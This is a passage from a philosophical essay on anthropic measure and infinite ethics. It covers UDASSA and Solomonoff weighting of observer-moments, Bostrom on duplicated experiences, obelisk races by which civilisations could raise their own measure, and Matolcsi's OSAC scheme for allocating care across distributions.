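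It also considers a stranger case, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits to his former student Andy Drucker. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose a computer runs an encrypted simulation of your brain, and the only key is in another galaxy. Anyone here would see the machine only turn random-looking strings into other random-looking strings.

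A program could still extract your experience by locating both the computer and the key, but the extra bits would lower the weight. If each takes 100 bits to find, the pointer's contribution falls from 2^−100 to 2^−200. An agent who cares by measure should then be almost indifferent to the torture of an encrypted person if the key is hard enough to find, though it is hard to see why the location of a key should make pain matter less.

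### Existence or care

Dai replied to Christiano's post by asking whether the distribution was an objective measure of how much each observer-moment exists, or just a measure, possibly approximate, of how much Christiano cared about each one. Dai said he was still going back and forth between the two himself. He usually called the first reading UDASSA. For the second he suggested "UDT-UMC", short for updateless decision theory with a universal measure of care.

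Dai thought the second reading could avoid some of the trouble with thick computers. Suppose you learn that you live in a simulation on wires two atoms thick. The person who runs it will either move you to wires one atom thick or flip a coin and shut the simulation down if it lands tails. Each option halves your expected weight, so under UDASSA you should be indifferent between them. Dai asked whether anyone would be. Under UDT-UMC nobody has to be, because care can be related to Solomonoff weight without being equal to it. Many people think human values are too complex to reduce to a simple formula, and Dai saw no reason why a measure of care should be as simple as possible if they are right.

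Thickness may not be the main cause of our reaction to this example. Suppose the thick computer is replaced by two thin ones that run the same simulation in separate buildings, and the owner will either switch one off or flip a coin to decide whether to switch off both. Most people would probably still prefer to lose one for certain, although anyone who counts copies should be indifferent here too. An agent with this preference could value the square root of the total, as with quantum branches. Dai's example is therefore as much evidence against caring in direct proportion to the number of copies as it is against caring in proportion to measure.

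Dai also pointed out that UDASSA doesn't determine what you should expect after being copied. Suppose a machine copies you at time 0 and copies the copy at time 1. UDASSA gives a weight to each of the three resulting people, but it has no rule linking their moments to your earlier ones. So it doesn't settle whether you should expect to be the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3. A strict follower of UDASSA would say there is no such thing as remaining yourself. Christiano had already partly accepted this, writing that he wouldn't try to be selfish because he didn't know how. An altruist needs to know only how much each moment counts.

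### Does a second brain add a second experience?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined a very similar computer five years earlier in *Quantity of experience* (2006), where he thanked both Dai and Finney for comments. He first asks how many experiences there are when two brains are in the same conscious state. He calls the view that there are two "Duplication" and the view that there is one "Unification."

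Bostrom defends Duplication partly on moral grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and torturing someone might be less wrong if an exact copy of their brain state existed elsewhere. Unification would also mean that your own brain could begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state found nowhere else, and stop at 10:34.

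He thinks an infinite universe makes the problem worse. Random processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification we could not cause any pain or pleasure that wouldn't exist anyway. Bruno Marchal, a member of Dai's mailing list, called this "wishful thinking". He held that ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some histories are rarer than others. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up counting each distinct experience once and uses a measure instead.

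Bostrom also argues that counting duplicate experiences as one would undermine evidence from observation. Suppose the true temperature of the cosmic background radiation is 2.7 kelvins. In an infinite universe, some observers will wrongly measure 3.1, but far more will measure 2.7, which is why a reading of 2.7 supports the true value. If there is just one of each possible experience, however many brains have it, that majority disappears. Christiano similarly said that removing duplicates leads to serious problems with Boltzmann brains.

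UDASSA avoids both of Bostrom's problems without answering his question. It assigns weight to a pattern of experience, and with plain coordinates, a second copy adds programs that output that pattern. Two experiences of weight 1 contribute as much to a weighted sum as one experience of weight 2.

The only defender of Unification that Bostrom found was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons exchange their matching parts one at a time until all the matter has changed places. Zuboff argued that if you are one of these brains, no single exchange moves you across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so you were on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there can still be two experiences at every moment, one for each brain, whichever brain is yours.

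### Splitting a copper wire

Bostrom imagines dividing a copper-wire computer in stages to find out when one experience becomes two. He first pictures a plane running along the middle of each wire, with no current crossing it. He then puts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was, and finally moves the two halves far apart. Picturing the plane changes nothing, and the halves already work separately before he moves them, so the second experience must begin when he adds the insulation.

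Without the insulation, current could have flowed through the lower half of a wire if something had blocked the upper half. The insulation removes that possibility without stopping any current that was actually flowing, and it lets each half process different inputs independently. So Bostrom counts one experience for a thick wire and two for a pair of insulated wires. His test also answers Christiano's question about physical contact, because two layers that can run independently count as two computers even while they touch.

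The change from one mind to two can also be gradual. If builders duplicate only single components and join the outputs again after each one, there is still one mind, because a single logic gate is too simple to have an experience. As the duplicates run through longer stretches of computation before their outputs are joined, parts of the experience begin to occur twice.

Bostrom then considers computers with unreliable parts. Suppose each part gives the right output only 99% of the time, but on one lucky run they all do, so the computer goes through the same states as a reliable one. If we make the parts gradually more random, we end up with pure noise that happens to imitate the program, which Bostrom thinks would produce no experience. He finds a sudden cut-off implausible, so he concludes that there can be a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85.

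In that case there would be less of the experience, in the sense that one person in pain involves less pain than two people with the same pain, but the experience wouldn't be fainter. Bostrom's quantity of experience therefore resembles a measure, because it varies continuously and the person having the experience can't detect it. But Bostrom's quantity depends on how reliably and independently the parts work, whereas the weight in Christiano's example depends on how many places a program can read the experience from.

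### Three ways to count

The table gives each rule's total for the same simulated hour, with one thin computer counting as 1. The measure figures use plain coordinates as pointers.

| Rule | One thin computer | Two thin computers | One double-thickness computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count distinct experiences | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Count physical copies | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Follow measure | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the simulated hour is agony. Someone who counts distinct experiences wouldn't object to running it a second time, which is the main reason to reject that rule. Someone who counts physical copies would object to splitting the wires with insulation, because by that count it doubles the agony. Someone who follows measure wouldn't mind the insulation but would object to adding a second layer of copper. Neither change would affect anything the person inside thinks or feels.

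The objection to the insulation seems easier to defend, because the insulation lets the machine run two different lives, even if it never does. The extra copper only adds another place from which a program could read the same life, and no such program needs to be running anywhere.

Another of Christiano's readers proposed a rule between the first two. Two nearly identical descriptions would count for less together than two very different ones, and most people would surely prefer a world of different people to one person on a very thick and inefficient computer. The rule is attractive for good lives, where variety seems valuable in itself, but much less so for agony, since a second victim is no better off if the first feels exactly the same.

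### Why Dai gave up UDASSA

One of Dai's reasons was the mad scientist's game, in which 91 of the 100 copies of you follow a 0, but your family does better if you guess against 0.

Finney suggested letting the copies live apart for a few days before they guess. They would then be 91 different people, and the thought that you were probably in the larger group would be compelling. You would still guess against 0, so Finney thought that ignoring a probability in this game doesn't show that the probability is wrong. Dai agreed about the guess but answered, "we end up ignoring it, so why bother?" He argued that one can always choose correctly by considering the measures of the outcomes one cares about.

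Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the list, observed that the game copies you but not your family, and that a selfish reward would change the problem. If a correct guess instead gave each copy a pleasant hour, then over the ten possible rolls, guessing 0 would reward 91 copies and guessing against 0 would reward nine. Anyone who counts physical copies should then guess 0.

Following measure leads to the same guess only if every copy gets full weight. A commenter on Dai's repost, *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, objected that a program needs about 6.5 extra bits to specify which copy it means. If so, the 91 copies share the weight of one person, which favours guessing against 0 by nine to one. Counting distinct experiences also favours guessing against 0 if the scientist throws the die only once. If all ten rolls happen in different universes, the same pleasant hour exists whatever you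 guess, so the guess doesn't matter when only distinct experiences count.

Dai's other reasons were the arbitrary choice of universal computer and the possibility of structures that no computer can generate. He first tried a replacement, the "set theoretic universal measure", in which a structure's weight depends on the length of its description in a formal set theory. It covers much more of mathematics, but someone still has to choose the set theory. It also leaves out any device that could decide the truth of every statement about sets.

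Dai then decided that he didn't need an objective measure. UDASSA samples observer-moments from such a measure, but without the sampling, a caring measure is enough. He still thought UDASSA was useful as a "stepping stone" to a more general kind of rationality.

### What a finite agent could adopt

The limit view gives no reason to choose among the three rules, because each is short to state. One program could list experiences and skip the repeats. Another could test whether two machines can run independently and, if so, count them separately. A third could add up Solomonoff weights, though it could only approximate them. All three programs must also recognize an experience, which may take a very large number of bits but should take about the same number for each.

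The dominance theorem doesn't favour the thick computer much either. With plain coordinates, doubling the thickness of the wires doubles the ceiling on how much an agent can care about the person inside. But for the earlier agent with 1,000 bits of values, and a moment that takes 500 bits to specify, the ceiling is far above 1 either way.

The choice among the rules is therefore a question of value, and an agent can also combine them. It could count every physical copy of a pain but count a repeated pleasure only once. That rule is slightly longer than the others, but this is no objection if Dai is right that a measure of care needn't be as simple as possible.

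## Actions that raise a world's own measure

Under UDASSA, a mind on thicker wires gains weight because a program can read it from more places. A civilisation could gain much more weight by making itself easier to find. In 2026 Matolcsi considered what would happen if everybody wanted something like Dai's arrow. He gave two cases, crediting them to a comment by two people he calls Ryan and Vivek.

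### The obelisk race

In a universe crowded with civilisations, a pointer to a moment in any one of them must be long, because it has to specify something like a galaxy, a star and a date. Suppose one civilisation builds a golden obelisk larger than any other. A short program can then find that civilisation by running the universe, comparing the obelisks and going to the largest. In an endless universe the search would never finish, so the pointer also needs a few bits for a date at which to stop. If the builders hold a party around the obelisk, the moments of that party get a lot of weight.

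Suppose the obelisk shortens a moment's pointer from 200 bits to 40. That multiplies the moment's weight by 2^160, or about 1.5 × 10^48. One second at the party then carries more weight than 10^38 ordinary lifetimes.

This makes the incentive look bigger than it is, because there can be very many ordinary moments. A 40-bit pointer carries 2^−40 of the universe's weight, about a trillionth. If a thousand civilisations share the rest equally, each already has about a thousandth, and winning the race raises its total by less than one part in a billion. If 10^20 civilisations share it, each has only 10^−20, and winning multiplies that by about 90 million. So the race is worth entering only if the universe is very crowded or there are a great many such contests. There may well be many contests. Matolcsi calls the obelisk a joke example and expects real competitors to run computations that are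 easy to describe but need a great deal of computing power, such as working out extremely late digits of π.

The first obelisk does some good by these weights. If nobody builds one, the 40-bit description picks out some tall pointed rock, and its share of the weight goes to a place where nobody lives. The first obelisk moves that share to living people. A second, larger obelisk only moves it from one civilisation to another, because the description carries 2^−40 of the weight however much gold the winner uses. Matolcsi therefore expects the race to become essentially zero-sum quite quickly.

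The outcome can be even worse in terms of resources. Suppose two civilisations have 100 units each, and winning is worth 60. If both build tiny obelisks using almost no resources and chance decides which is larger, each can expect about 130. But either could spend one more unit, win for certain and end up with 159. Its rival then has a reason to spend two. If both end up spending 50, each keeps 50 and has an even chance of the prize, for an expected 80, which is less than the 100 each would have had without the prize.

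### Deals between civilisations

The civilisations could agree to keep their obelisks small. Most of them are too far apart to talk, so they would need acausal trade, in which each side keeps a bargain because it predicts the other will too. In one version, evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent knows that similar agents face the same choice and treats its own restraint as evidence of theirs.

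*Moral public goods are a big deal*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example of how much people can gain from a bargain. A million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something they all value, such as happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, so without a deal everyone makes simulations. If they all agree to make the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies of it instead of one galaxy of simulations, and so does a thousand times better.

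If one galaxy owner cheats, the others lose only about a millionth of the shared good. An agreement to limit obelisk height is far more fragile. If every civilisation but one stops at ten metres, the cheat can take the whole prize by building to eleven. The more closely the others keep the agreement, the less a cheat has to build to win. Among 10^20 civilisations, some will probably not reason in the way acausal trade requires.

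Matolcsi also suggests that civilisations could pool their resources and build one obelisk too big for any cheat to beat. But it would stand in one place, so they would have to agree on who gets to live beside it, and civilisations that can't reach each other couldn't send gold to it. He thinks that trade would slow the race, but that everyone would still put a significant part of their resources into it.

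(Rivalry over short descriptions had come up before in a different setting. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* discusses civilisations that try to corrupt other people's Solomonoff forecasts and choose their targets partly by what their rivals will try to influence.)

### Creating worlds by writing

In the second case, physicists discover that our universe has very simple laws and so a lot of weight. But it will run out of usable energy, so nobody can live in it forever. Mathematicians design a better world with unlimited time and resources, and people add scans of their own brains to its program. Nobody in our universe can run this program, because it never ends. The program is also so long that the better world has negligible weight, about 2^(-10^16) if the program takes 10^16 bits.

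So people print out the program and spread copies of it across the galaxies. A much shorter program now generates the ideal world. With invented but generous figures, it needs 300 bits for our laws, 40 bits to find the most common text in our universe, and 10 bits for an instruction to run that text. The ideal world's weight rises to about 2^−350, which is 2^−50 of our own universe's weight. If 10^20 civilisations share our universe's weight equally, that is nearly 90,000 times the share of the civilisation that did the printing. Printing would be the best thing these people ever did. Matolcsi thinks this is very silly, and compares the case to a scheme in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*.

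A world's Solomonoff weight is a fixed mathematical quantity, so in a sense nobody can change it. But whether people print the text is part of what our universe's program produces, and if they do print it, a short program for the ideal world existed all along. An updateless agent chooses as if its choice settled such facts, so it still has a reason to print the text.

The same reasoning implies that printing the program of a world full of torture would be one of the worst crimes in history, even if no computer in our universe ever ran it. Someone could also demand money not to print it.

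### Accepting the result

Someone who believes in degrees of existence could accept this. UDASSA already implies that a person's weight can depend on the thickness of a wire or the distance to an encryption key, so perhaps it can depend on an obelisk too. Matolcsi objects that a decision theory is at least suspect if it tells him to spend everything on outbuilding his neighbours. He also finds it very strange that piling up gold could affect how real something is.

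One of his readers proposed a less mysterious explanation for the connection. Perhaps civilisations throughout the multiverse run simulations and tend to choose worlds with simple laws and places that are easy to pick out. Over time, more and more observers would then live in such places, in such worlds. The largest obelisk would matter because simulators would take an interest in it and run the party again.

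This gives the builders a physical effect to aim at, but it makes Solomonoff weight only a rough guide to that effect. The reader acknowledged that simulators may have to run a whole universe to find a place with a short pointer, which would use resources. The relevant quantity would be the number of times somebody runs the party, and whether repeated runs matter morally is still disputed.

### Charging for computing time

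Another reader asked whether Schmidhuber's Speed prior, which also penalises running time, would stop the manipulation. Matolcsi concluded that it would change little, because doubling the running time adds only about one bit to the penalty. Aliens who lived six billion years after the Big Bang would have about a one-bit advantage over us, which we could easily overcome with a bigger obelisk. Printing would also still work. The ideal world's program already contains the uploaded minds, so they can start living as soon as it runs, and reaching them takes little more computation than our universe had already used.

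The reader replied that finding the largest obelisk could take an extremely long time, since the program might have to run the universe far into the future. If it has to search the first 10^20 years, while an ordinary pointer to us needs only about 10^10, the search takes ten billion times as long, which adds about 33 bits. The obelisk saved 160 bits, so its builders still gain 127. The search would have to take 2^160 times as long as the ordinary one to cancel the 160-bit saving.

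A harsher penalty could prevent the race. But Matolcsi points out that ordinary history also takes a lot of computation. A strong enough penalty would favour theories on which the world began yesterday, with all our memories in place.

### Excluding manipulation

In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi treats the weights as values and expects his eventual weights to include a "no shenanigans" clause that excludes manipulation. He accepts that people who build an obelisk make their moments easier to describe, but this doesn't make him care about them more. In a footnote, he admits he might care a little more, because beating all the aliens would be glorious. He suspects that every formally defined weighting is open to such tricks, and he denies that a moral theory has to be mathematically elegant.

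The clause is hard to state. Imagine two equally large obelisks, one built as a tomb and the other to gain weight. If the clause discounts only the second, how much the people near an obelisk count depends on why it was built, which is unfair to anyone born there later. If it discounts both, it needs a list of the other features that can shorten a pointer. These may include mountains and stars, and even a star's position could be the result of someone's action.

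An agent who uses the clause still tracks a measure in one sense. The adjusted weights are non-negative and can add up to 1, so they are a measure, and the agent's care is proportional to them. But on the tracking view, a person's care can be wrong because it departs from the measure, whereas this agent changes the measure whenever it conflicts with what the agent cares about.

The clause makes sense if simplicity is a proxy, a convenient sign of something else that matters. People who use a proxy should ignore it wherever somebody has manipulated it, as a school should ignore exam results after learning that the answers had leaked. But they must also explain what simplicity is a sign of. Someone who thinks simple things are more important in themselves, as Garrabrant does, has less reason to make an exception, because the obelisk really does make its surroundings simpler to describe. Matolcsi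 notes that Garrabrant's dialogue contains no such exceptions and says he doesn't know what Garrabrant would think of the case.

The most radical way to avoid manipulation is to weight everything equally. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) offers a way to evaluate endless futures without discounting them. It gives divergent sums precise infinite values using the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large ones. An agent who counted every moment in full would gain nothing from a shorter pointer. By contrast, *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) argues that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals, we must care about some of them more than others, and value must depend on whose point of view we take. That fits Matolcsi's idea that each agent chooses its own weights, but it gives him no reason to weight by simplicity.

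### Drama instead of simplicity

Matolcsi sees little reason to give simplicity a special place, and he illustrates this by proposing to weight worlds by how dramatic they are. The most dramatic possible world gets half the weight, the next gets a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, for a total of 1. An agent could then try to make things go well in proportion to these weights, which he finds about as compelling as using simplicity. To the objection that nobody can define drama, he replies that the agent is already trying to increase goodness, which is no easier to define.

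Ranking worlds by drama has a problem that ranking them by simplicity avoids. If one can always add another betrayal, there may be no most dramatic world to receive the weight of one half. A shortest program always exists, and there are only finitely many programs of each length, so an agent can always list worlds in order of complexity. This technical advantage makes simplicity convenient for building a weighting, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to care about simple worlds.

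The limit view doesn't favour simplicity here either. If a program of a billion bits could rank worlds by drama, an agent whose values contained that program could adopt weights based on the ranking without violating the dominance theorem. The theorem would only imply that the most dramatic world can't be much harder to describe than the ranking.

A commenter objected more directly to simplicity, arguing that a short description is not obviously a good proxy for moral importance. On this view, our world is interesting because it combines rich rules with a very specific history. A short pointer may pick out something conspicuous or generic, and minds that are harder to compress might even matter more. The commenter thought this might be why many people consider killing one human worse than slaughtering many animals.

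Compressibility alone can't determine how much a world matters, since random noise is harder to compress than any mind. Weights also can't keep rising with complexity forever. If infinitely many worlds share a finite total, only finitely many can have more than any given weight, so sufficiently complicated worlds must get very little. A defender of simplicity could also count richness as part of how good a life is and leave the weights unchanged, but would then be accepting the commenter's main point that a short description is no sign of importance.

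Matolcsi illustrates the point with a voice from a burning bush, which announces that we live in the most just and merciful world, full of spirits and miracles, and gives an excellent explanation of why there is evil. He asks whether you would walk away because you had already decided to care only about mathematically simple worlds. A follower of Solomonoff wouldn't have to, because some program generates the bush, and after hearing the voice, most of your choices affect only worlds that contain it. The example is a stronger objection to simplicity weights when a choice affects both worlds with the bush and simpler worlds without it, because those weights would give almost no weight to anyone near the bush.

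### Matolcsi's proposal

Matolcsi calls his alternative Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care, or OSAC. The agent starts with many distributions of weight over worlds and moments and decides how much each distribution matters. Some put more weight on simple laws, and others on drama, beauty, or the places where things are already best or worst. Broad, natural distributions matter more than narrow, contrived ones. If the agent cuts a distribution in two, the parts together should matter less than the whole.

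The value available from each distribution has a limit. Suppose one distribution covers all of space and time, with a discount of 1% per billion years, and gets 2% of the agent's care. Filling everything it covers with joy is worth the full 2%. An act that raises the joyful share from 0.2% to 0.3% adds 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00002, to the agent's total. If astronomers find a hundred times as many stars, the distribution is still worth at most 2%, so a theory that implies more people can't outweigh all of the agent's other concerns.

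In the comments, one reader identified this limit as the step that keeps Boltzmann brains, or any other enormous population, from dominating, and asked whether ordinary utilitarianism with a caring measure would fail without it. Matolcsi agreed that the limit was crucial. If theory A turns out to involve a trillion times more people than anyone thought, A may dominate a distribution that covers both A and B, but it can't reduce the care reserved for B.

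The limit also has a drawback, similar to a familiar objection to average utilitarianism, the view that the average quality of life is what matters. If the universe contains a hundred times as many stars as we thought, rescuing one planet fills a hundredth as much of the distribution, even though the people on that planet are in just as much danger.

### How observation narrows the weights

An agent with OSAC keeps its starting weights, but its observations change where its actions can do good. When a reader asked what kind of updating this was, Matolcsi described a policy of getting a sword if you have seen many dragons and not getting one otherwise. This policy does well under a distribution with many dragons and under one with none. An agent that has seen no dragons doesn't get a sword, but it still cares about the worlds with dragons.

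This is how Matolcsi estimated that the distributions unrelated to simplicity have only about 1% of the influence on his choices. He assumed that 0.1% of his care goes to simple worlds as such, and he gave the same 0.1% weight to the idea that a simple-looking world is the best place from which to help, say, the most dramatic world.

Another reader asked why those two numbers should be related. Matolcsi replied that both depend on how odd it is to give mathematically simple physics a special value. He argued that if it is odd for him, it should be equally odd for a god who created our world to recruit people for a more dramatic one. This is the weakest step in the proposal, because Matolcsi's own tastes are little evidence of what such a god would want.

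The 0.1% cancels out only if the two numbers are equal, and he relies on that cancellation when he says its exact size hardly matters. If the second number were 1%, the other distributions would have about 71% of the influence at that stage of his calculation, instead of his 20%. After his remaining discounts, they would have about 9% instead of 1%.

For the sake of that 1%, Matolcsi recommends becoming someone who would make good decisions in a very strange situation, since he has no other idea how to help a dramatic world. He adds that he should perhaps call his grandparents a bit more often than he would if he cared only about a materialistic universe.

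### Larger and smaller worlds

OSAC also handles comparisons between theories that imply very different numbers of inhabited worlds. Matolcsi adapts a case from Bostrom in which two equally plausible theories each imply a million worlds, each with a different value of some physical constant from 1 to 1,000,000. On theory A, every world can support life, while on theory B only one can, but B doesn't specify which. We measure our constant and get 343,551.

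A common way of reasoning favours theories in proportion to how many observers they imply, which makes A a million times more likely than B. Matolcsi thinks this is much too confident. He uses the weights below, which he admits are invented, with the broadest distribution set to 1.

| What the distribution covers | Weight | Share the agent can affect |
|---|---|---|
| All worlds, both theories | 1 | half |
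| All worlds, theory A | 0.1 | all |
| All worlds, theory B | 0.1 | almost none |
| Inhabited worlds, both theories | 0.5 | all |
| Inhabited worlds, theory A | 0.05 | all |
| Inhabited worlds, theory B | 0.05 | all |

The agent can affect 1.2 units in total. The last row is almost the only part that depends on B, so the agent should bet on B as if its probability were 0.05/1.2, or about 4.2%. If nobody could ever fill a noticeable part of all the worlds, inhabited or not, only the last three rows would count, and the figure would be 0.05/0.6, or about 8.3%.

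Now suppose B had predicted 343,551 in advance. Counting observers gives B a probability of only 50%, because each theory implies exactly one inhabited world that matches the measurement. OSAC makes the agent nearly certain of B. If A is true, people who see this number occupy one world in a million and can affect only a millionth of each distribution, whereas if B is true, they are the only people and control the whole last row.

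Both answers seem sensible, but they depend on giving B's inhabited worlds a row of their own. Matolcsi wouldn't do that if A and B differed only in how a coin had landed. He worries that he could keep inventing weights until a problem came out the way he wanted. For example, one reader commented that a person could reserve some care for Boltzmann copies of themselves, who would then weigh heavily in their decisions, and OSAC doesn't forbid this.

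The rows for inhabited worlds also lead to something close to the obelisk. Suppose two quantum branches have equal weight. In one, a cruel civilisation keeps a trillion people in misery, at −1 each. The other is empty, so the average over inhabited branches is −1. If we fill the empty branch with a trillion people whose lives are neither good nor bad, the average improves to −0.5. Matolcsi concludes that even someone who cares only about reducing suffering may have a reason to spread through space. He calls this OSAC's weirdest conclusion and the one he is least comfortable with, because spreading doesn't help the victims.

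He notes that one could drop the distributions that cover only inhabited worlds and count suffering as a share of all space and time. Filling empty regions with neutral lives would then improve nothing, because they would already count. But without those distributions, the agent would give B a probability of only about 50% even after B had predicted the constant exactly, which is no better than the result of counting observers.
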